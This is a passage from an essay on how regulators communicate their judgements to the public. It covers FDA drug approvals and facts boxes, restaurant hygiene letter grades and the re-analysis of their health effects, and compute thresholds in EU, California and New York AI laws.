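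Participants also chose between two imaginary cholesterol drugs and between two imaginary heartburn drugs. One cholesterol drug reduced heart attacks, while the other had only lowered cholesterol, a surrogate endpoint. The heartburn drugs were equally effective, but one was new and the other had been on the market for eight years. Some participants first read a brief explanation. The explanation about new drugs, reproduced in a presentation to the National Academies, warned that rare but serious side effects may emerge only after larger numbers of people have used a drug.

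The explanations helped. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports that 71% of people who read an explanation chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who did not. For heartburn, 53% chose the older drug, compared with 34%. Some explanations also advised people what to choose, but these worked no better than the plain facts, according to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. An agency could therefore correct some of the misunderstanding without telling patients what to do. Still, nearly half of those who had just read the warning about new drugs chose the new one anyway, and real patients may see an advertisement months before they decide.

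Schwartz and Woloshin suggested that such knowledge might have dampened enthusiasm for Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes (quoted in Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011).

Official labels can mislead people further. In 2012 Congress created the "breakthrough therapy" designation to speed up work on drugs for serious conditions. A drug can qualify when early evidence suggests a large improvement over existing treatments, but most people think of a breakthrough as something that has already happened. Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues tested the word in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). Each participant read one of five descriptions of a cancer drug that had shrunk tumours in about half of patients,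 with effects that lasted seven months. As The Rheumatologist reported, one version gave only the facts, another added "promising", and a third added "breakthrough". The last two explained that the evidence was provisional and that the drug might need further trials to keep its approval.

Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* reports that 31% of people who read the "breakthrough" version wrongly believed the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10% to 16% of those who read the fuller explanations. When all the participants then chose between two drugs for a life-threatening condition, only one of which was described as a breakthrough, more than 90% chose that one. The FDA has to use the word "breakthrough" because Congress chose it, but it also called such drugs "promising" in about half of its press releases about them, which it was not required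 to do.

Press releases can also hide how provisional an approval is. When the FDA granted accelerated approval to Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, in 2004, it announced that the manufacturer had "committed to continuing its trials". The National Academy of Medicine's *FDA and the Media* points out that the trials were a legal requirement and that the approval depended on their results. Readers of the announcement could easily have thought the company was being conscientious.

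*What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Deak, 2016) describes a survey of 692 American physicians that found major gaps in their understanding of both approval and the breakthrough designation. This weakens the intermediary view, which suggests that patients can rely on their doctors to know better. Doctors usually consult the drug's official label, which the company writes and the FDA approves. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that labels for new cancer drugs include fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers thought important.

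### A one-page table of benefits and harms

Schwartz and Woloshin's remedy was the drug facts box, a one-page table that shows what happened to people who took a drug and to similar people who did not. It takes most of its numbers from the FDA's reviews. Their example was Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors may add to an antidepressant when the antidepressant alone is not enough. After six weeks, patients who took Abilify had improved by an average of 3 points more on a 60-point depression scale than patients who took a placebo. Compared with the placebo group, an additional 11% of patients on Abilify had a clinically important improvement, but an additional 21% developed severe restlessness. The magazine advertisement for the drug gave no figures for its benefit and listed restlessness among common complaints such as nausea.

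They and H. Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomised trials in 2009. The Doctor Will See You Now reports samples of 231 people for a pair of heartburn drugs and 219 for a pair of heart drugs, all aged 35 to 70. Everyone saw advertisements for both drugs. One group also got a facts box for each, and the other got the standard small print. The drugs had invented names but real trial data.

| Result | With facts boxes | With standard small print |
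|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the heartburn drugs had similar side effects | about 80% | 38% |
| Knew how much a heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

The first row comes from Schwartz and Woloshin, the third from Reuters Events' *A Modest Proposal*, and the others from Wiencke in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. Wiencke also reported that 65% of the people without an info box overestimated the heart drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

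These gains are far larger than those from the Bank of England's plainer summaries, partly because the standard advertisements used for comparison contained no numbers on benefits, so people without a box could only guess. The trials show that a table of results is much better than nothing, but not that this table is better than other ways of presenting the same figures. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial stake in the idea by 2013, when they disclosed that they had co-founded and held shares in a company called Informulary.

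### Why the FDA did not require it

The FDA had been considering the box for years. In 2007 and 2008, some of its medical officers tried drafting boxes. They liked the idea but found boxes hard to write for drugs with several uses or many trials. An advisory committee endorsed the box in 2009. The following year, in the Affordable Care Act, Congress told the FDA to decide whether standardised summaries of this kind in drug advertising would improve decisions, and to propose rules if so.

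In the largest of the agency's own three studies, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol saw an advertisement for an invented drug. When a print advertisement gave the benefit as both a frequency and a percentage, 42% of people could later report how many patients in 100 the drug would help, compared with 3% when it gave no numbers. But the numbers did not change people's attitudes to the drug or their intention to take it.

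In its final report to Congress, *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, the FDA accepted that numbers can help people remember and understand a drug's effects, but declined to propose a rule. It reasoned that any format would have to work across all promotional material, and that no single box could fairly represent the evidence for a drug with several uses or conflicting trials. A box that reported only the largest or latest trial might mislead people about the rest of the evidence.

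That difficulty is real, and it resembles the trouble with a single severity rating for Fukushima. But the FDA demanded a lot by looking for one format that would suit every drug. It conceded that a box might work for drugs with one use and straightforward trials, and it could have started with those. Schwartz and Woloshin had proposed a separate box for each use, which would have solved part of the problem. The finding that numbers didn't change people's intentions is also weaker than it looks, because participants saw only one drug, whereas in the 2009 trials the box helped people choose between two.

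Wang and colleagues were still recommending formats like the facts box in 2026. The medication guides that pharmacies hand out with some drugs list each drug's harms but usually not how likely they are, and do not show how well it works.

### The approval of Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large, nearly identical trials of the drug in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial seemed to have declined slightly more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial found no benefit.

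In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether they could reasonably treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten of the eleven voted no, and the other was uncertain. Seven months later the FDA granted accelerated approval on different grounds, which the committee had not assessed. The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged this surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

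The House committees on Oversight and on Energy and Commerce spent 18 months investigating the FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). FDA reviewers and Biogen had set up a working group to go through the data together. BioPharma Dive reported that investigators counted 115 meetings, calls and extensive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, but could not establish the true total because the FDA had no clear record. The agency and the company had also jointly written the briefing document for the FDA's advisers, which obscured disagreement within the agency, according to the Associated Press' *Alzheimer's drug approval by FDA 'rife with irregularities,' Congress finds* (2022). The FDA replied that it had based its decision on the data and that talking to companies often is part of its job.

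The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, then examined 24 accelerated approvals. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* reported that the inspector general had concerns about three, including Aduhelm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* reported that the FDA's files showed only 13 meetings with Biogen, but Congress had found at least 40. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) added that the inquiry had found no malfeasance or systemic problem, and that the FDA had agreed to keep better records.

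So the evidence of capture is limited. The FDA worked unusually closely with Biogen and then made a decision that benefited the company, but Carpenter and Moss require a consistent pattern to call something capture, and the inspector general found that Aduhelm was generally an outlier. Patients' groups had also pressed for approval, so the FDA may have been trying to satisfy one of its audiences at the expense of another.

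### Who could have spotted the problem

Someone who knew only that the FDA had approved Aduhelm would have had no reason to doubt it, and the 39% who took approval to mean a drug was "extremely effective" would have been badly misled. But newspapers reported the main warning, which anyone could understand, that ten of the eleven advisers had voted no. The FDA had also overridden its advisers in 2008 to approve the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer, then revoked that approval in 2011 after further trials. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, a study of the Avastin case, suggests treating such disagreements as an early warning and explaining them to the public.

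A facts box could have helped too. Wang and colleagues reproduce one for Aduhelm, from a foundation that Woloshin leads. It shows that the two trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and that the drug caused brain swelling or bleeding in some patients. The FDA had said that drugs like this were too complicated for a box. However, combining the trials was a judgement, and the dispute was about whether the favourable trial deserved more weight. A layperson could read the box but would still have to trust whoever chose what to put in it.

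Some evidence suggests that people would use such information. In an experiment on uncertainties about new drugs, Cherla found that participants' decisions depended most on whether the FDA had approved a drug on an unvalidated surrogate endpoint, which made a difference of 14.6 percentage points, and whether the size of the drug's effect was uncertain.

Ordinary readers could not have discovered the FDA's dealings with Biogen, however, since even the FDA did not know how many meetings it had held. Intermediaries did notice something, and in December 2020, six months before the approval, the campaign group Public Citizen asked the inspector general to investigate the collaboration. The inspector general opened an inquiry only in August 2021, two months after the approval.

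The alarm did not prevent Aduhelm's approval, but it did limit the damage. Some insurers refused to pay for the drug, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would cover it only for patients in clinical trials. Few people took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Meanwhile, these insurers were calling an approved drug experimental, and patients who thought approval meant it was proven to work could reasonably have concluded that the insurers were just saving money.

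### Frankness about vaccines

Regulators may worry that if they explain the weaknesses in their evidence, people will refuse treatments that would help them. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this in 2021 in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Their experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Participants read vague, openly favourable or openly unfavourable descriptions of a vaccine.

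The worry was partly justified, since people who read a frank account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it. But they also trusted the health authorities more, whereas the earlier experiments on stated uncertainty had found only a small loss of trust. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

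A vaccination campaign faces a hard choice given this result, since it may need as many people as possible to accept the vaccine this month. A drug regulator has less reason to hesitate, because its job is to judge drugs rather than promote them, and some patients who turn down a drug after reading honest figures are making a sensible decision. But the experiments measured immediate reactions, so they can't show whether the extra trust would last or make people more likely to accept the next vaccine.

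### Publishing the rejections

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For decades it kept most of these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients relied on the company's account. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* (2025) cites a 2015 FDA analysis, which found that companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness from their disclosures. When the FDA wanted a new trial, companies failed to mention it 40% of the time.

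In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters under the slogan "radical transparency". The slogan overstated the change. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, noted that all the letters concerned drugs the agency had later approved, and that most were already public, though harder to find. The bigger change came that September, when the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, which Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, described as the first of their kind that the public could read. The FDA also promised to release new letters as it issued them.

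The FDA stopped publishing drug rejection letters in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The petition argued that companies should have more say in the process and that the FDA had to remove all confidential information from the letters. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026) reported that officials confirmed the pause to its journalists in July and that the agency published 14 letters a few days later. The FDA has since proposed a rule that would give the policy a firmer legal basis, but until it takes effect, one company's objection can interrupt publication for months.

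Publishing the letters seems to have made companies more honest. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts say companies now have less room to contradict the FDA's account. Outsiders still can't see the passages the agency blacks out or the minutes of its meetings with companies. The minutes would have contained the evidence about Aduhelm if the FDA had kept them all.

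Publishing these letters is transparency in the narrow sense, because they are technical and mostly help investors, rival companies and journalists. The European Medicines Agency does more for ordinary readers. It publishes a question-and-answer document about each refusal on the Friday after its experts meet, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. The full documents follow once the decision is final. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that the experts also argued the FDA could do more to make its disclosures successful.

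### Trust in the agency since 2024

Public confidence in the FDA fell just as the agency was becoming more open. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, regularly asks Americans whether they are confident that the FDA provides trustworthy information about public health. The share who were confident fell from 73% in September 2024 to 63% in August 2025 and 59% in August 2026. Over the same two years, the share who were "very confident" fell from 23% to 11%. People's confidence in their own doctors and nurses hardly changed and was 87% in August 2026, so this was not a general loss of faith in medicine.

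The rejection letters probably did not cause the fall in confidence. Few members of the public would have read them, and the fall followed party lines even though the letters were available to both parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) found that from 2021 to September 2024, between 87% and 94% of Democrats and people who leaned Democratic had confidence in the FDA and two other federal health agencies. By August 2025, only 65% to 70% did. Republicans' confidence in the FDA rose slightly over the same period. Between September 2024 and August 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, the health secretary in charge of these agencies.

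People also distinguished between the agencies and their leaders. In February 2026, 67% were confident in the career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% were confident in the leaders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026). In a spring poll for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026), 68% thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced the agencies' recommendations too much, but most also supported the government's new dietary guidelines. By August the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of vaccines, Vinay Prasad, had left.

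Any effect of the Aduhelm controversy is hard to see in these figures. In the Annenberg surveys, confidence in the FDA was about as high in 2024 as in 2021, despite the drug's disputed approval and a damning report from Congress in between. That comparison is rough, because the 2021 question was about Covid-19. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* discusses another series, in which trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell nearly 20 points before 2023. Trust in the FDA followed a similar course once the survey included it, but the question in that series was also about the pandemic.

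None of these surveys asked whether people trusted the FDA to approve drugs. A respondent might distrust what its leaders say about vaccines and still readily take an approved blood pressure pill. KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) found that 56% of adults had little or no confidence in agencies like the FDA to recommend childhood vaccine schedules, which is much more politically charged than most drug reviews. To find out whether approval itself had lost authority, a survey would have to repeat the 2011 question about what approval means and then ask whether people still believe it.

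## Restaurant hygiene grades and the cost of a simple score

A letter grade in a restaurant window is about as easy to read as an official judgement can be, and people see it as they are deciding where to eat. In November 1997, a local television station in Los Angeles aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for hygiene grade cards, and the county began issuing grades in January 1998.

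The county had inspected restaurants for years. Inspectors start from 100 and deduct a fixed number of points for each fault. In 1998 they deducted 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 5 for badly washed utensils, 3 for signs of cockroaches, and 2 for a working but dirty toilet. On the new cards, a score of 90 or more became an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the numerical score. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, and most required it within a year.

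Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change. They estimated that compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. With compulsory cards, diners evidently used the letters, as revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

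The health result attracted the most attention. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced these admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, introduced restaurant grades after the study appeared.

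### The outbreak behind the health result

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the health result did not hold up. They had planned to judge a randomised trial of grading around Seattle by hospital admissions, but admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added the illnesses that California doctors and laboratories must report.

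The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. Contaminated eggs, apparently mostly from a single large ranch, had made people ill across Southern California, and cases peaked in 1994 and 1995. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, so illness was already falling when Los Angeles issued its first card. Northern California had no such outbreak, so when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of the state, the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

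Ho and colleagues then ran the original calculation on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, but the calculation produced the same "benefit" there.

The original model also wrongly assumed that admissions for food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food-borne admissions were falling and the others were rising. Jin and Leslie had used the other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because restaurant hygiene should not affect them.

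Ho and colleagues show how much this matters when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. They measure changes in logarithms, where 0.10 is roughly 10%. The original model averaged the trends in food-borne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles into a single fall of 0.05. In Los Angeles, food-borne admissions had fallen by 0.20, which looked like 0.15 more than in the rest of the region. Other digestive admissions in Los Angeles had risen by 0.09, which looked like a gap of 0.14 in the opposite direction. The model combined the gaps into an apparent benefit of 0.28, or about a quarter fewer admissions. When the researchers let the two trends differ, food-borne admissions had fallen by 0.19 in both places, other digestive admissions had risen almost equally, and the benefit disappeared.

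In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but they found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards' benefits might have spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, considered this unlikely because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the decline had begun in 1994. They also argued that any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and only gradually elsewhere. They noted that Jin and Leslie now accepted the corrected model as more trustworthy.

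The re-analysis removes the main evidence that the cards prevented a lot of illness, but it does not prove that they prevented none, and it did not retest the findings on scores and revenue. Officials or commentators had cited the illness evidence in 61% of the debates over adopting grades that Ho and colleagues identified. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a guide for local policymakers, cites a 13.1% fall in Los Angeles hospital admissions in its case for grading.

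### How nearly everyone gets an A

Once an A is worth money, a single point can matter a lot. Suppose an inspector in Los Angeles finds food at the wrong temperature, badly washed utensils and a dirty toilet. The restaurant loses 12 points and gets a B, with a score of 88. If the owner had cleaned the toilet that morning, or the inspector had chosen to overlook it, the restaurant would have scored 90 and received an A, even though the two faults most likely to make someone ill would still be there.

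Now imagine 100 restaurants, 30 of them in this position:

| Score | Restaurants at first | After the 88s gain two points |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 20 | 20 |
| 94 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 40 |
| 88 | 30 | 0 |
| 84 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total with an A** | **50** | **80** |

The average score rises by only 0.6 points, but the number of As rises from 50 to 80. Diners can now infer less from an A, because it covers everything from a nearly spotless kitchen to one with two serious faults. A B has become a clearer warning, because only restaurants scoring 84 still get one. The scores would be the same whether 30 owners had cleaned their toilets or 30 inspectors had overlooked dirty ones.

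Jin and Leslie found a spike of this kind at 90 after the cards came in, and thought lenient inspectors were the more plausible explanation. The pattern was more extreme in San Diego, which had graded restaurants since 1947. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found 703 restaurants there with a score of 90 and only two with 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. One San Diego inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but reported usually giving a warning instead.

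San Diego's scores still contained useful information that diners could not get from the letter grade alone. A restaurant that scored below 95 had a 47% chance of reaching 95 at its next inspection, compared with 80% for one that had scored 95 or higher.

New York introduced grades in 2010. Its grades varied widely, but Ho found that a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its cleanliness later. Ho thought the city's complex scoring rules were a likely reason. Before grading began, a city audit had found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 violation points and others 50. Ho found no discernible health benefit from the grades. Ho also found that grading took inspectors' time away from the restaurants that posed the greatest risk, because restaurants that missed an A got a second inspection to settle their grade. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft study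 from New York University, found that grading improved inspection scores, though lenient marking could have the same effect.

Clear grades may therefore make a regulator more likely to favour the industry in one respect, because they give every restaurant a stronger reason to press for leniency. Health officials in a national survey that Ho cites described political pressure to raise grades. Those reports fall well short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss require. Corruption also occurs without letter grades. New York prosecutors charged 28 of the city's 70 restaurant inspectors with extortion in 1988, more than 20 years before the city introduced letter grades.

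People can also misread a letter grade. In one survey that Ho describes, only 22% of college students would eat at a restaurant with a C, compared with 65% of food safety professionals. The professionals also disagreed among themselves about what a C meant. Kim and Martin (2021) note in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that researchers know little about what people learn from regulators' ratings in general.

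### When experts must explain themselves

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a deeper objection to public legibility in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). Experts often have good reasons that outsiders cannot follow without years of training or close familiarity with the subject. If experts must justify every decision to the public, they can act on their real reasons and invent simpler ones for public use, which is the kind of deception O'Neill warned about. Or they can make only decisions they can justify in public terms, and give up some of the good decisions their expertise made possible. Nguyen thinks experts may eventually come to think in those terms themselves.

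Nguyen does not conclude that institutions should stop being transparent, because transparency can expose corruption and bias, and sometimes that is worth the loss of expertise. But the loss does harm even when the experts are honest and the public is reasonable.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when they are weak and outsiders distrust them, because a calculation looks less arbitrary than a personal judgement. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, adopted more rigid methods for comparing costs and benefits as railroads, electric utilities and rival agencies challenged its projects. French state engineers had more prestige and security, and could rely more on their own discretion.

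Restaurant inspection fits parts of both arguments. Until July 1997, Los Angeles inspectors deducted points for specific faults and for their overall rating of the restaurant: 5 points for "good", 20 for "average" and 40 for "poor". A kitchen with no listed faults could therefore score only 80 if the inspector thought it average. The county then dropped the overall rating from the score and kept the fixed deductions. It did this six months before the cards and four months before the television report, so neither can have caused the change. But the change shows that a score can lose information when it leaves out an inspector's general impression. New York introduced its points system partly to make inspections more objective, as Porter might have expected, but the audit showed how much the results still depended on the inspector.

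Many public health specialists had doubts about grades for reasons similar to Nguyen's. About 400 American cities graded restaurants in 1951, but most later stopped. The FDA, which publishes a model food code for local governments, dropped letter grades from it in 1976 and numerical scores by 1993. It wanted inspectors to concentrate on the stages of food preparation where contamination is most likely, and to help restaurants control them. Faults in floors, walls and ceilings are easier to score, but they may be a weaker sign of whether the food is safe. Some critics quoted by the Transparency Policy Project argued that grading penalises restaurants whose cuisines use different preparation methods.

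However, expert judgement was not always reliable before it became a number. Among 190 inspectors in Tennessee, the average score each gave ranged from 69 to 92 out of 100. Some may have inspected worse restaurants, but part of the gap probably reflects habit or temperament. Nguyen's argument is strongest where experts' private reasons are good, but outsiders who cannot follow those reasons have trouble telling whether they are.

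### Reporting a judgement without replacing it

A regulator can answer much of Nguyen's objection by letting experts decide on their own terms and then publishing a simple summary of the decision. Bank of England policymakers set interest rates using all the economics they need, and a plain-language report explains the result without determining it. Similarly, a hygiene inspector could record that a kitchen seems badly run despite having few listed faults, and the public summary could present this as a professional opinion.

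Relying on inspectors' discretion only works if other experts review their judgements, since the public can't. Supervisors could send a second inspector to a random sample of restaurants and compare the results. Without such checks, discretion could protect lazy or corrupt inspectors as easily as perceptive ones.

Intermediaries also need access to the detailed record. Ho recommends publishing complete, machine-readable inspection data alongside the simple grades. Ho discovered the bunching at 90 through San Diego's online inspection reports, and no diner could have seen it from the letter grades. Some of an inspector's reasons will never fit in a database, though, so even a complete record cannot fully replace review by people who know the work.

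The hardest condition to meet is that the summary must not put pressure on the judgement it reports. Nobody at the Bank of England gains or loses money because of how its summary describes a decision. A restaurant can lose several per cent of its revenue over one letter grade, and the county intended the grade to have consequences. The same pressure could affect the colours that determine how closely the NRC inspects a reactor, or letter grades for AI companies if customers or investors came to rely on them. Layered communication is therefore a better answer to Nguyen when an institution explains its own decisions than when it rates the firms it oversees.

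A regulator that must rate firms can choose a simple message that is harder to inflate. San Francisco and the review website Yelp tested a warning shown only for restaurants with poor scores and high-risk violations. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of the project, found that posting ordinary scores on Yelp had reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to those with higher scores. The warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get another. A warning still needs a cut-off, and restaurants near it have a strong incentive to plead with the inspector. But far fewer restaurants are near it than near the boundary for an A, so supervisors could check the close cases themselves.

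## Rules triggered by computing power

Laws on advanced AI also use cut-offs, but these are set in arithmetic operations rather than hygiene points. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

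For language models, engineers often estimate training compute (C) with the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

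C = 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but the extra data would probably make little difference to what the model could do.

The hardware provides a second estimate. If the developer used 10,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 9 × 10^24 operations would take 26 days. Training would cross the EU's threshold on the 29th day.

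*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why lawmakers chose computing power as the measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, while most dangerous abilities can only be tested afterwards. Outsiders such as cloud computing companies could check it without seeing a developer's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. Most importantly, computing power roughly tracks capability. In data on 231 language models, those trained with more computing power were generally better at predicting text.

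### The thresholds in law

The EU presumes that a model above its computing threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore treats it as a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

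The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reflects the text as of late July, gives the same number and marks no amendment. The amendments mostly concerned other parts of the Act, including the rules for "high-risk" systems, which the EU postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Someone who read that the EU had delayed its rules on high-risk AI could easily think this included the rules on the most powerful models.

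California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

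New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after legislators had brought it closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws could still face a federal challenge, because a presidential order of December 2025 raised the possibility of suing states over AI laws.

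The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the act, prints the threshold as "10º26", with a small circle in place of the raised exponent. Davis Polk's summary and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, repeat the error. An ordinary reader might not recognise this as a number, though a judge would know what the legislators meant.

Correctly printed, the numbers can still mislead, because 10^25 and 10^26 look almost the same. The example model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach California's line, ten times as many as it needs to reach the EU's. Four hypothetical models sold in both places show how the rules differ:

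| Training compute | Developer's revenue last year | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | $2 billion | No presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Presumption of systemic risk | Basic duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | $600 million | Presumption of systemic risk | Full duties |

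### What the number misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, such as better data or more efficient designs. A model just below a fixed threshold is therefore likely to be more capable each year. Companies have also been spending more on training. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer's largest training run would grow from the EU's threshold to California's in about 18 months.

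A threshold can therefore miss efficient models with worrying abilities and still catch large ones that are no longer near the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU's threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

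The formula also fits modern training less well than it fit older methods, because it works best for the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions or reason through problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage. If the developer in the example did the same, its total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.13 × 10^25, and the model would cross the EU's threshold with no more text in the first stage. Some models improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

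Compute is even less closely linked to particular dangers. More compute tends to improve a model's average performance across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. A regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know about a few specific skills. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is in turn a poor guide to risk. Cohere develops AI models and has a stake in how governments regulate them, but Erben and colleagues, who favour thresholds, accept much of its argument. They add that a capability may become less dangerous as society builds defences against it. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, objects that a test based on one number departs from the technology-neutral approach of the original AI Act.

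Supporters reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter. It helps the regulator choose which models to examine first, without legally classifying them as dangerous, and other rules can deal with how people use AI. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

This reply works better for models that the filter catches by mistake than for those it misses. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing. But a dangerous model below the threshold escapes the extra duties until the Commission notices it, and California has no similar backup for models below its own threshold.

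### Exceptions and changes

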